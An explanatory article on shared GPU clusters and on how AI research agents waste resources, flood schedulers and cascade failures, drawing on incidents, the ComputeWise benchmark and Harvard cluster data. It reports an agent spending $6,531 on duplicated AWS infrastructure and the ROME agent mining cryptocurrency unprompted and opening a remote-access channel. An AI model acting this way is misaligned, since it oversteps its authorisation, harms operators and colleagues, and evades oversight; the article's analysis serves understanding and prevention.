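# Runaway jobs and cascading resource failures caused by AI agents on shared GPU clusters

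## How a shared GPU cluster works and what its users depend on in common

A GPU cluster is a group of computers fitted with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models train and run. The computers, or nodes, share one fast network and one storage system. Because clusters are expensive, universities and companies usually have many teams share one, and a program called the scheduler queues everyone's jobs and assigns them to nodes. A runaway job is a job, or a chain of jobs, that keeps using more resources than its task needs because nothing in it makes it stop. People have long created such jobs by accident, through a bad loop or a forgotten script. AI agents now write, submit and monitor jobs on the same clusters, and they can make the same mistakes faster and while their users sleep.

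A faulty job usually affects other users' work too. An agent that submits far too many jobs can overload the scheduler, so nobody's jobs start. Code that opens millions of small files can slow the storage for every user, and a forgotten experiment can hold GPUs that another team needs for a training run. One such failure may set off others, which is called a cascading failure. These problems arise during assigned work, so they differ from the deliberate theft of computing power.

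### One training job, from login to last checkpoint

Suppose a researcher wants to train a language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 64 GPUs spread over eight nodes. The researcher first connects to a login node, a shared front-end machine. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) explains that people usually edit, compile, move data and submit jobs on login nodes, and run sustained computation on compute nodes. Often only convention and a few limits keep heavy work off the login node, where one process that takes too many resources slows everyone who is logged in.

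The researcher writes a job script on the login node. This is a short file of commands that begins with a request for eight nodes, 64 GPUs, a certain amount of memory, and at most 48 hours. The researcher then uses a single command to submit the script to the scheduler, which on many research clusters is Slurm, an open-source program from the company SchedMD. According to SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide*, Slurm allocates nodes to users for a period, starts and monitors the work on them, and manages the queue of pending work. The University of Twente's *Slurm HPC Scheduler* describes the architecture as one central controller on a management node and a small worker program on every compute node. Submitting a job only adds a record to the controller's queue, and the job runs when the resources become free.

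One submission can also create many jobs. If the researcher wants to try 1,000 settings on a small model before the big run, one extra line in the script can turn the submission into a job array of 1,000 near-identical tasks. Each task has its own index number, and the scheduler starts them separately as resources become free. By default, Slurm limits an array to about a thousand tasks, but sites can raise the limit.

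The order of the queue depends on priority, a number that the controller computes for each waiting job. It is typically a weighted sum of several factors, such as how long the job has waited and how large it is. Fair-share is the factor that matters most between groups: it lowers a user's or group's priority as recent usage exceeds the group's share. Slurm's older formula shows the idea most plainly:

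F = 2^(−U/S)

Here S is the group's assigned share of the cluster and U is its share of recent usage. For a group with a 10% share, F is 1 if it has used nothing, 0.5 if its usage is 10%, and 0.125 if its usage is 30%. Older usage counts for less, with a default half-life of a week. Slurm's newer default method ranks groups differently, but heavy past use still lowers a group's priority. Because fair-share counts only past usage, an agent's burst of jobs starts near the front of the queue if its group has used little recently. Where a site computes fair-share for a whole research group, as Zheng and colleagues describe, usage by one member's agent lowers the priority of everyone in the lab.

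Our 64-GPU job needs all eight nodes at once and is useless with only seven (56 GPUs). Most people use "gang scheduling" to mean starting a parallel job only when all the machines it needs are available together. Slurm normally allocates nodes this way, but the term has a different meaning in Slurm. SchedMD's *Gang Scheduling* uses it to mean that jobs take turns on the same machines, by default in 30-second slices.

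Without backfill, the cluster would waste a lot of capacity while the training job waits for eight nodes. Suppose five nodes are idle now and the other three will be free in six hours. The scheduler reserves all eight from that point, which would leave 40 GPUs idle for six hours, or 240 GPU-hours. Backfill lets smaller jobs run on the idle nodes ahead of their turn, as long as they do not delay the reservation. A two-node job can start at once if its time limit is five hours, but not if it is ten, because it could then overrun the start of the reservation. Backfill therefore depends on users declaring accurate time limits. An agent that requests the maximum for every trial "to be safe" makes its own jobs hard to place and the schedule harder to fill for everyone.

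Some sites also allow preemption, which means stopping a running job to give its resources to a more urgent one. Slurm's *Preemption* explains that, depending on the configuration, the scheduler may cancel the preempted job, put it back in the queue, suspend it until the other job finishes, or make the two share resources. The choice matters a lot for a training run, because a cancelled run keeps only what it has saved to disk.

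Universities as well as big companies use this machinery. *TACC* (Xu, Wan and colleagues, 2021) describes a machine-learning cluster at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that uses Slurm for fair-share scheduling, backfill, user quotas and preemption, and keeps everyone's data on a networked file system.

Six hours later the eight nodes are free. The controller contacts the worker program on each, and the training script starts and begins to load data. On most large clusters the data sits in a parallel file system, which has two kinds of server. Metadata servers store each file's name, size, permissions and the location of its contents. Data servers store the contents, often splitting a large file across many servers so that clients can read the pieces in parallel. To open a file, a node contacts a metadata server, then fetches the contents directly from the data servers.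 The number of files can therefore matter more than their size. Reading a hundred gigabytes stored as a million small images requires at least a million metadata operations, compared with a handful if the same amount of data is in a few big files.

During training, each GPU works on its own portion of the data. In the usual synchronous method, all 64 GPUs combine their results at every step before any of them can continue. If one node stalls on a slow file read, the other seven wait while holding their GPUs, and the scheduler still lists the job as running.

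The job periodically writes a checkpoint, a saved state from which an interrupted run can resume. With a common training method, the state takes about 14 bytes per parameter, so a checkpoint of this model is roughly 100 gigabytes. If the job writes one every hour and crashes at a random moment, it loses half an hour of work on average, or 32 GPU-hours, and has to wait in the queue again for eight free nodes.

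The job ends when the script finishes or crashes, or when the 48 hours run out. If the time runs out, Slurm signals the processes to terminate and, by default, kills any that remain 30 seconds later. The nodes then return to the pool, and Slurm records the usage in the accounting database. Many training runs need longer than any time limit allows, so researchers commonly write scripts that save a checkpoint near the end of the job and submit a new job to continue from it. This is normal good practice, but it means that the time limit on each job doesn't limit how long a chain of jobs can run.

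### Kubernetes, and a cluster of 155,410 GPUs

Many companies run their GPUs under Kubernetes, which was developed largely around web services. Slurm users submit work that has an end, whereas Kubernetes users describe a desired state, such as "four copies of this program, each with eight GPUs", and send it to a central service called the API server. Control programs keep comparing that description with what is running and create any missing pods, which are groups of one or more containers that run together on a node. If a pod dies, Kubernetes will often start another, which is more useful for a web server than for a broken experiment. A time limit is optional. The standard scheduler was designed to place pods one by one, so sites that train large models have tended to add tools such as Kueue or Volcano for queues, quotas and gang scheduling. Users can send commands to the API server from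 their own machines, so there may be no login node.

Alibaba's internal cluster is one such cluster. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed six months of its records, covering 155,410 GPUs in 37,707 nodes and 14 million jobs from 81 departments, an average of nearly one new job every second. The largest single generative-AI job held more than 2,000 high-end GPUs at once and used over 800,000 GPU-hours. The records leave out the pre-training of the very largest models, which typically runs on dedicated clusters.

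Each department has a quota that its requests cannot exceed. High-priority jobs keep their resources until they finish, while cheaper low-priority jobs may lose theirs to a high-priority job at any time. Batch inference, where a model works through a large file of inputs with nobody waiting, is almost all low-priority. Development sessions, in which people write and debug code interactively, are 99.6% high-priority, because a sudden stop would destroy unsaved work. Li and colleagues do not separate agents from people, but a coding agent's trial runs would naturally fall into the high-priority class, where the scheduler cannot reclaim a GPU from a stuck session.

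The GPUs in a cluster this size are also not fully interchangeable. Over 99% of the jobs specify one model of GPU, so they cannot use a free GPU of another model. Location matters too, because nodes connect to the network through access switches that each serve 32 to 64 nodes. In Alibaba's benchmark, GPUs under the same switch exchanged data with 27% more bandwidth than GPUs under different switches. A fairly small number of badly placed jobs can therefore keep a large job waiting while thousands of GPUs elsewhere are idle.

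### What everyone shares

Quotas and priorities divide the GPUs among users, but the services around the GPUs are harder to divide, and every user's work depends on them. The table lists the usual effects on a Slurm cluster when one of these services fails, though details vary with the configuration.

| Component | What stops for everybody | What usually carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler (the controller) | Submitting, cancelling and looking up jobs; no waiting job starts | Running jobs, though their nodes stay idle once they finish |
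| Accounting database | Usage reports; changes to accounts and limits | Scheduling, from the controller's own copy of the accounts |
| Login nodes | New sessions, editing and submission; anything running on the failed node, agents included | The queue and the running jobs |
| Metadata servers | Opening, creating, listing or deleting files; jobs freeze at their next such request | Computation on data already in memory, and some reads of files already open |
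| Network | Parallel jobs, which hang or crash; access to storage and to the scheduler | Single-node jobs that use only a local disk |
| Name service | New logins, new connections between machines, many job starts | Connections that already exist |

The name service translates machine names into network addresses. Through a related directory, it also translates user names into the numbers Linux uses to identify the owner of a file or process. Few people think about the service until it fails, and then errors appear in programs that seem unrelated to it.

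Authentication is also easy to overlook. SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* tells administrators to synchronise clocks, users and groups across the cluster, put the same secret key on every node, and start the authentication service before Slurm. If that service fails on the controller's machine, the controller rejects every command, even if the scheduler is otherwise working.

The accounting database stores usage records and the list of who may run what. Its loss is probably the least urgent in the table for an hour or so, because the controller keeps new usage records in memory until the database returns. But where a site enforces the list, SchedMD notes, no new job may run unless a matching record for its user exists. If the controller restarted during a database outage without a saved copy of those records, it could not accept new jobs from anyone.

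Administrators protect the most important of these services with spares. The University of Twente's page mentions an optional fail-over machine for the Slurm controller, and metadata servers commonly come in pairs. A spare helps when hardware breaks but does little against overload, because the same requests then go to the second machine. A service can also stop people's work just by slowing down. If a file listing takes four minutes, most users will reasonably conclude that the storage is down.

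### An agent in the user's account

A research agent is a language model in a loop that writes code, runs experiments, reads the results and decides what to run next. It can do all of this without human involvement. The model only produces text, so a program called the harness gives it tools and carries out its commands. In a typical round, the model outputs a command to submit a job, and the harness runs it in an ordinary shell and adds the scheduler's reply, a job number, to the model's input. In later rounds, the agent might check the queue, read the log, find an error, change a line of the script and submit it again.

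The harness runs under the account of whoever started it, so the scheduler receives the same request it would receive from the user. To tell the two apart on a Harvard cluster, Zheng and colleagues had to infer which commands came from agents by checking whether each process descended from a known agent program. Running under the user's account gives an agent the access it needs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a post of May 2026, explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, has its user's files, shell and network because coding agents are of limited use without them. A cluster's permissions, quotas and fair-share all attach to the account, so four agents working for one researcher draw on one allowance. Unless someone has connected them, none of the agents has any record of what the others have submitted.

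In October 2026, two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a news report on the company's figures. Each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days of work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

OpenAI's own account of that month, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the gain may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. Agents succeeded unaided at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 35% of assignments to launch one, which is the step that claims the GPUs. The percentage does not distinguish between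 a failed launch that needs only a researcher's correction and one that leaves a misconfigured job on a few hundred GPUs.

Use is also very uneven. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, nearly ten times as much. One person in the top tenth could therefore overload a cluster sized for the typical user. Use is growing too, as Emberson finds in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

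*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although the company's computing power had also grown a great deal. Researchers there now take their infrastructure problems to agents. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This saves time, but it probably means that the people who run the infrastructure hear about odd behaviour later than they used to.

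Anthropic gives comparable figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, which tracks how much of the company's research AI performs and how well people oversee it. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August the company's model Claude led 26% of AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did not work fully autonomously in any measured area. Around 30,000 agents were at work at any given time on the most-used internal platform. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions from August, an average of over 370 a second.

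These are counts of agent activity, most of which surely never reaches a scheduler. The closest figure for cluster jobs comes from the Harvard cluster, where Zheng and colleagues attributed more than half of all submissions in July 2026 to agents.

Anthropic wrote in its May post that a year earlier it would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It said that this level of access is now routine and makes its developers more productive. The company distinguishes the chance of a failure, which better training and safeguards have steadily reduced, from the damage a single failure could do, which grows as capability and access increase.

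## What counts as runaway consumption by an agent

An agent's consumption counts as runaway when somebody authorised the goal, the agent uses more than the task needs, and nothing in the agent, its harness or the jobs they have started makes it stop. It still counts as runaway if it ends only because a colleague notices and cancels the jobs or a credit card reaches its limit. Heavy use isn't a fault in itself, because the cluster is there for large experiments.

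The authorisation condition distinguishes accidents from theft. If attackers copy a researcher's key and run their own models, the use may look the same as an accident on a dashboard, but nobody assigned that work. Need is the hardest condition to judge because it depends on the question being investigated and what evidence would answer it. The stopping condition distinguishes a runaway from ordinary waste. A job that requests eight GPUs and uses one is wasteful, but it ends when its script finishes or it reaches its time limit, whereas a script that resubmits itself after every crash can go on for weeks.

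Runaway consumption can involve resources other than GPU time. An agent that queries the scheduler about the queue many times a second uses no GPUs, but it takes up capacity on a service that everyone shares.

### A $6,531 bill for a job that needed a $5 server

In May 2026 an agent met all three conditions in about a day while trying to join DN42, a hobby network whose members practise running the kind of routing systems the internet uses. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the agent's first message to the network's administrators. Its user had asked it to connect to the network and create an index of it by the following week, when the agent's Amazon Web Services (AWS) key would expire. The user had therefore authorised the goal, and it wasn't outlandish. According to Lan Tian, DN42's members mostly tolerate port scans, which check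 what services each machine offers, if the person scanning announces them, lets others opt out and keeps to a reasonable rate.

The agent had full access to the AWS account. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), it chose five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services, to scan at 20 gigabits per second. It then applied its set-up template repeatedly and duplicated the whole installation. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Community members estimated that a server costing $5 a month would have been enough.

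Choosing oversized servers probably explains only a small part of the bill. Five of them cost roughly $260 a day at list prices, so most of the money must have gone on the duplicates, the extra services and data traffic. Nothing in the set-up capped these costs. According to InfoQ, AWS's billing data lags by up to 24 hours. AWS's budget controls use the same data, so they act after the money has been spent.

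*An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI assistance, quotes later parts of Lan Tian's account that complicate the case. The agent wanted to scan a block of about 2^120 addresses every hour, which no number of servers could do. The $5 estimate must therefore refer to a sensible version of the goal, since the task as described had no finite cost. Some DN42 members also set out to waste the agent's tokens and AWS money after seeing the plan, so they may share responsibility for part of the bill. The agent had the information that it was wasting money, since it urged the maintainers to hurry because its servers were standing by and using up credits.

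Almost all of the loss fell on the person who had started the agent. DN42's volunteers lost some time. They would have lost much more if the scan had gone ahead, because it would have sent up to 100 gigabits per second into a network where many members' connections carry between 0.1 and 1 gigabit per second.

### The same error on a fixed cluster

If an agent finishes its work but fails to release 64 GPUs for another 15 hours, it ties up 960 GPU-hours. On a rented cloud at about $7 per GPU-hour, that costs the customer roughly $6,700, about the same as the DN42 bill. Other customers hardly notice, because the provider usually has more machines to rent out.

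On a university cluster the GPUs are already paid for, so the error adds little expense beyond some electricity. But it can delay colleagues' work. Another team's 64-GPU training run may start 15 hours late, which also delays the people waiting for its results. If nobody else wanted the GPUs that night, the error doesn't affect other users.

How much others lose therefore depends on how busy the cluster is, and the relation is steep. In the simplest textbook queue, with one server and jobs that arrive at random, the average wait W in multiples of the average job length S is

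W/S = ρ/(1−ρ)

where ρ is the share of time that the server is busy. Raising ρ from 0.50 to 0.55 lengthens the average wait from 1 job length to about 1.2. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 lengthens the wait from 9 to 19. A cluster with many nodes has shorter waits than this, but the curve bends the same way, so an agent that wastes 5% of a nearly full cluster does far more harm than one that wastes 5% of a half-empty one.

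A bill also warns of excessive use, though late, and a cluster that doesn't charge for GPU-hours loses that warning. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that thieves used $600,000 worth of model access over three weeks at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no spending ceiling, and the staff were used to large volumes and odd errors. This was a theft, not a runaway, but an accident would have gone unnoticed for the same reasons. A cluster without charges is in much the same position. The closest thing it has to a bill is fair-share, which also takes effect only after the GPU-hours have been used.

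Runaway consumption can harm other users in ways besides making them wait, and GPU-hours are a poor measure of those harms. A flood of jobs can slow the scheduler while using almost no GPU time, and an unnecessary high-priority job that runs for ten minutes can preempt another team's run and destroy hours of unsaved work.

### ROME and the mining

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from Alibaba about training an agent called ROME, describes a case that could look similar on a usage chart. Alibaba's cloud firewall detected the training servers probing internal systems and producing traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a break-in or a faulty configuration, but when it checked its logs, the alerts coincided with episodes when an agent was running code. The agent had used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and in one instance it had opened a remote-access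 channel to an outside machine. It had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks didn't require them.

On this account, the case falls outside the definition because the mining served a purpose that nobody had assigned, and a better estimate of what the task needed would not have prevented it. The training work still lost GPU capacity, as it would have in an accident.

A later explanation brings the case closer to counting as runaway consumption. *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, a forum discussion of the paper, quotes a follow-up from Alibaba saying that the model had been asked to audit the security of a server with abnormal processor use. It departed from the task and simulated a miner to create a suspicious process. If that is right, the goal was authorised and the mining was a bizarre way to pursue it, so whether it was a runaway depends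 on whether anything in the task would have ended the mining. One commenter also notes that the paper places the episode under data collection, before ROME's reinforcement learning, so the agent may have been one of the stronger models that produced ROME's training examples. The paper's account is much fuller than the follow-up, so the case is still better excluded, though with less confidence than its fame would suggest.

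### Forty evaluations and two questions

Both incidents were discovered because something outside the agent raised an alarm. Waste that triggers no alarm is probably far more common, but measuring it requires knowing what each task needed. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026) solved this by giving agents research questions whose answers were already on record.

The agents in this benchmark use simulated GPUs. An agent's script launches as a real program, and a modified version of PyTorch, a standard library for training models, detects the GPU work in it. The simulator finds a recorded run of the same work, waits as long as that run took, and returns the recorded results. Both the timing and the results have to be realistic, because the agent uses the results to decide what to run next. As a check, the team reran 194 of the jobs on real GPUs without an agent, and all 14 decisions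 that depended on training speed came out as recorded.

The size of a sweep doesn't show whether the task needs it. For example, one set of jobs has 40 evaluations of eight methods for handling a language model's key-value cache, the memory that holds the model's working record of the text so far. Each evaluation takes between five minutes and 8.1 hours, and together they take 36.1 GPU-hours. If the task is to fill in a table of results for all eight methods, an agent that launches all 40 is behaving correctly because the table requires every one, however large the sweep looks to a colleague in the queue.

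Another task has the same 40 evaluations, but the goal is to find which methods score within 2 points of the uncompressed model on every workload. Once a method fails one short evaluation, its remaining evaluations can't change the answer. The task therefore needs only 19 evaluations and 9.0 GPU-hours, and an agent that launches all 40 uses four times the GPU-hours it needs.

A task's wording can also make it harder to tell which runs are unneeded. Two of the tasks ask which training set-up to adopt and also request "each setup's mean" result. Pakhomov and colleagues count further runs of a set-up as unneeded once it has failed on speed, but they concede that the phrase can reasonably be read as asking for them. Some of the measured waste may therefore come from agents following a loosely worded request. When they reworded one of the two tasks, three models still took at least 1.29 times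 as long as a careful schedule, though each model had only two runs.

### Busy for 19 hours

The clearest example of waste on busy GPUs is a task with nine candidate optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. A candidate qualifies only if it trains no more than 25% longer than the baseline and reaches a loss (a measure of error) at least 0.005 lower. The task's files offer 50 training runs, five for each candidate and five for the baseline. After half an hour, the log of a first run is enough to rule out eight of the nine candidates. A careful engineer would stop those eight and finish only the ten runs for the remaining candidate and the baseline, which takes 4.0 hours on four GPUs.

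When Pakhomov and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 this task, it completed all 50 runs. It found the correct answer, but took 19.0 hours and kept the GPUs busy for 93% of that time. The tokens cost about $2, and the GPU time would have cost about $520 at cloud prices. Part of the gap comes from the files, which list five runs for every optimizer. But even an agent that started all 50 runs could have finished in 6.5 hours by stopping each one once the rule had decided it.

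This run falls just short of the definition of a runaway. The goal was authorised and the agent used far more than the task needed, but the waste was bounded because the agent stopped at the end of the list. However, it stopped only because the list ran out, regardless of whether it had found the answer. An agent that invents new experiments as it goes has no list to exhaust, and ComputeWise does not test that situation.

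The team could break down the GPU time for 148 unassisted runs by eight models across the nine tasks. Work needed for the answer took 52% of that time, unneeded work took 22%, and the GPUs were idle for the other 26%. Of the 125 runs that reached a supported answer, 32 took at least twice as long as they would have on a careful schedule, and nine took more than four times as long.

Much of the idle time came from starting a long job late. The 8.1-hour evaluation in the results tables is 36th of 40 in one task's list. Agents that worked down the list reached it hours into the run, and the other GPUs then sat idle while it finished. Some idle time had simpler causes. On a data-filtering task, three Opus runs performed the same 16 training jobs, but the fastest held its four GPUs for 1.74 hours and the slowest for 3.68, partly because the slowest went two hours without training anything.

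These percentages come from tasks selected for waste, so they don't estimate how much research agents waste in general. The team screened 28 realistic designs and kept nine. It dropped twelve of the others because the agents wasted too little time on them. To be kept, a task also had to keep producing waste in at least one model after the team had tried two simple remedies.

### Why a hint and a scheduler did little

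One remedy was a one-sentence request that the agent keep every GPU busy until all the runs had finished. The other was a job scheduler inside the simulated machine, which started submitted jobs in order as GPUs became free. The table gives the share of GPU time in each condition for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Share of GPU time | No help | Hint | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle although a job could have started | 5.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
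| Idle with nothing to start | 22.4% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| Busy with unneeded work | 21.3% | 26.3% | 24.6% |

Both remedies reduced the idle time they targeted, but the share of useful work stayed at about half. Neither one affects which jobs the question requires or which should start first. An agent told to keep GPUs busy will find jobs to run on them. On the optimizer task, the agent launched fewer than the 50 available runs in three of six attempts without a remedy, but launched 49 or 50 in all twelve attempts with one.

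The choice of tasks makes the remedies look less effective than they are. On an earlier set of plain job lists, Sonnet divided fourteen jobs among the GPUs in advance and took 1.45 times as long as the best schedule. The hint reduced this to 1.02 times, and the scheduler reduced it to 1.08. A one-sentence hint may be enough when every job on a list is necessary and the only fault is poor packing.

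Pakhomov and colleagues then built a harness that makes the agent write a plan before any job starts. In the plan, the agent quotes the task's rule and states the purpose of each job. Some jobs are checks, which use the least compute that could rule out a candidate. The others gather the remaining evidence and run only after the candidate has passed its checks. An ordinary program then starts and stops the jobs, and wakes the agent only when a result needs judgement.

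In one run on the question about the 2-point margin, a short evaluation finished after 30 minutes with a score of 59.96, compared with 62.42 for the uncompressed model. The agent rejected the method seven seconds later. The program stopped one of its evaluations and removed two from the queue, including the 8.1-hour one. The run took 4.5 hours, while an unaided run by the same model took 9.7 hours.

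Across five models, the harness removed 82% of the time spent beyond the comparison schedules. The reduction was about 90% for the three Claude models, 63% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The team had tuned the harness on all nine tasks, so the reduction on new ones may well be smaller. The harness can enforce a stopping point, but someone still has to choose it, so the harness also fails when the plan is wrong. One task offers 49 training runs to compare three optimizers, and about half are enough if the agent tests the results along the way. Of 48 plans, 17 included no such test, so all 49 runs went ahead. On another task, every plan underestimated how long the longest job would take relative to the others.

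### What utilisation can reveal

Clusters usually report utilisation, the share of time that GPUs are busy. Low utilisation on allocated GPUs can expose a forgotten session or a gap between batches of jobs, but it doesn't prove a mistake. On the task with eight GPUs, even the best schedule the team computed left 17.6% of capacity idle at the end while one long evaluation finished.

High utilisation is very weak evidence that a job needs all the GPU time it uses. Of the 24 unaided runs that kept their GPUs busy at least 90% of the time, 16 took at least 1.25 times as long as the comparison schedule. The same problem occurs in jobs run by people. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis of a company's GPU cluster by Jeon and colleagues, in which successful jobs used an average of 62% of their GPU time after coming within 0.1% of their lowest training loss. Some of that extra training may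 have been worthwhile, but a utilisation chart would show all of it as productive.

Whether a GPU counts as busy depends on whether the cluster measures allocation or activity. In a 104-hour automated research campaign that the ComputeWise paper describes, jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available time, but device-reported activity was about 75%, a difference that allocation data alone would not show.

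None of these figures includes the effect on colleagues. The simulated GPUs had no other users, so the 15 extra hours in the optimizer run delayed only the person who asked the question. To measure this effect on a shared cluster, an administrator would have to check the queue for those hours to find which waiting jobs could have run on the four GPUs.

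## How a small error becomes a flood of jobs

A job flood is a burst of submissions large enough to degrade the cluster for other users. It can start with one extra line in a settings file or an agent that resubmits after every failure.

### Sweeps that multiply

A sweep trains the same model many times with different settings. If it tries every combination, the number of jobs is the product of the number of values for each setting:

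N = k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ

A sweep over six learning rates, four batch sizes and five random seeds creates 120 jobs. If the agent also tries three optimizers and four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the total rises to 1,440, although the file describing the sweep is only two lines longer. If each job takes 20 minutes on one GPU, the sweep uses 480 GPU-hours instead of 40.

A bug can then square the number of runs. Suppose the agent submits the 120 combinations as a job array, in which each task should use its index to pick one combination. If the agent doesn't pass the index to the training program, and the program loops over the whole grid by default, every task works through all 120 combinations. The cluster performs 14,400 training runs, while the queue still lists 120 jobs. If the program instead submits each run as a separate job, the scheduler receives 14,400 submissions.

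Agents already choose to run grids of experiments when they have the GPUs. SkyPilot, which makes software for running AI jobs on clusters and clouds, gave Claude Code 16 GPUs and a language model to improve. In eight hours the agent submitted about 910 experiments, almost two a minute, and improved the model's score by nearly 3%. It ran grids of 10 to 13 experiments at once, where an agent with one GPU would have to try one change at a time, and the grids also showed how the settings affected each other. This is a vendor's own demonstration, but there is no reason to doubt that it made good use of the machines. Each wave of experiments fitted the available GPUs, but an agent that sized its waves the same way on a much larger cluster would submit far more jobs at a time.

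A sweep does at least end when it runs out of combinations.

### Resubmission after failure

Suppose each job fails with probability p, and each failure leads to r new submissions. One original job then produces rp resubmissions on average, those produce (rp)² more, and so on. The expected number of submissions per original job is

1 + rp + (rp)² + … = 1/(1 − rp), if rp is below 1.

If rp is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. The same arithmetic describes an epidemic, where rp is the average number of people each patient infects.

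Take 200 jobs with p = 0.9, perhaps because nine nodes in ten lack a library that the program needs.

| Round | Submissions if r = 1 | Submissions if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original jobs | 200 | 200 |
| 1st resubmission | 180 | 360 |
| 2nd | 162 | 648 |
| 5th | 118 | 3,779 |
| 10th | 70 | about 71,000 |
| All rounds | 2,000 | no limit |

Resubmitting each failed job once multiplies the total work by ten, which is bad but finite. Resubmitting each failed job twice produces about 160,000 submissions by the end of the tenth round. With two resubmissions per failure, any one job's line of resubmissions has a one-in-nine chance of ending by chance, but the probability that all 200 lines end this way is practically zero.

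One failed job can easily lead to two new ones when two mechanisms handle the same failure. The job script might resubmit the job after a crash, while the agent reads the log and resubmits it too. An agent might also submit two possible fixes at once to save time, which is often sensible.

A submission command that times out can also create duplicate jobs. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide in the Amazon Builders' Library, warns that a request may have taken effect even if it timed out. A slow scheduler may have already queued the job when the command returns an error, so an agent that tries again can end up with two copies.

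Retries also multiply when several layers of software each retry failed requests. In the Amazon guide's example, five layers each try three times, so the database at the bottom receives 3⁵ = 243 times the normal load. A research agent can easily create the same problem on a smaller scale. If a training program tries three times to load its data, a script runs the program three times, and the agent submits the script three times, one missing file causes 27 failed attempts.

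The formula assumes that p stays constant, but it rarely does. An agent that installs the missing library lowers p, and the resubmissions die out. A typo in the script makes p equal to 1, so even one resubmission per failure produces 200 new jobs every round until somebody intervenes. The extra load from resubmissions can also raise p by causing timeouts. With r = 2 and p = 0.4, the 200 jobs lead to 1,000 submissions in all. If timeouts push p up to 0.6, rp rises from 0.8 to 1.2 and the number of submissions grows each round.

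### Backoff

The usual remedy for rapid retries is backoff, which means waiting longer after each failed attempt, typically twice as long. This gives people much more time to notice the problem. If the first wait is one minute, the waits before ten resubmissions add up to about 17 hours. Without any waiting, a job that crashes after 30 seconds could reach its tenth resubmission in five minutes on an idle cluster.

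Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* requires every program that calls another over the network to use backoff with jitter, a random addition to each wait. If a brief storage fault kills 200 jobs together and each is resubmitted exactly a minute later, all 200 submissions arrive in the same second. If jitter spreads them at random over the following minute, about three or four arrive each second.

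However, backoff changes neither r nor p, so if nobody intervenes the total may be just as large. Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, argues that backoff helps with a long overload only if it reduces the total work. This depends on whether a client waits for one request to finish before it makes the next. If an agent waits for each job's result before choosing another job, a delayed retry also delays everything it would have submitted afterwards. But an agent can also start 200 background programs that each keep retrying one job, and go on to submit new work. It then acts as 200 clients, even though the scheduler treats it as one user. In Brooker's simulations, backoff had almost no effect on the extra traffic from a very large number of independent clients, but worked well for a small number that each made one request at a time.

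Amazon usually also limits the number of retries. With at most three rounds of resubmission, the r = 2 case above stops at about 2,400 submissions, which is still twelve times the original number but which most schedulers can handle. Another method gives each client a supply of tokens and uses one for each retry. When the tokens run out, retries continue only at a slow fixed rate. Neither method makes a job succeed if it is bound to fail, and the Amazon Builders' Library advises against repeating a request unchanged when the request itself caused the error.

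### What agents did on Harvard's cluster

The best field evidence on how agents submit and resubmit jobs comes from Zheng and colleagues, who recorded activity on Harvard's research cluster of about 2,000 GPUs from 7 July to 1 August 2026. In that time, 1,611 users submitted 7.1 million jobs, or about three a second.

To identify agents, the team recorded the programs running on the login nodes. It took a full list every five minutes and used a lighter monitor that checked five times a second. The team labelled a process as an agent's if it descended from a known agent program such as Claude Code or Codex, and as a person's if it came from an interactive terminal and had no agent program among its ancestors. It left out all other processes.

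The 19.5% of users who ran agents submitted 55.8% of jobs and used 42.7% of GPU-hours. On average, they each submitted about five times as many jobs as other users. The table compares how agents and people behaved.

| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per minute (median) | 3.53 | 0.17 |
| Time to resubmit after checking and editing (median) | 16.3 minutes | 30.1 minutes |
| Resubmissions within ten minutes | 37.5% | 24.7% |
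| Jobs cancelled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Gap after a cancellation (median) | 3.2 minutes | 32.5 minutes |
| Jobs finished within one minute | 32.7% | 9.3% |
| Unchanged memory request after running out of memory | 3% | 40% |

The fivefold difference doesn't mean that adopting an agent makes someone submit five times as many jobs. People who adopt agents early may already have had more jobs to run, and the team notes that the two groups are different populations. The shares may also include jobs that agent users submitted by hand. Comparing the same researchers before and after they started using agents would be more informative.

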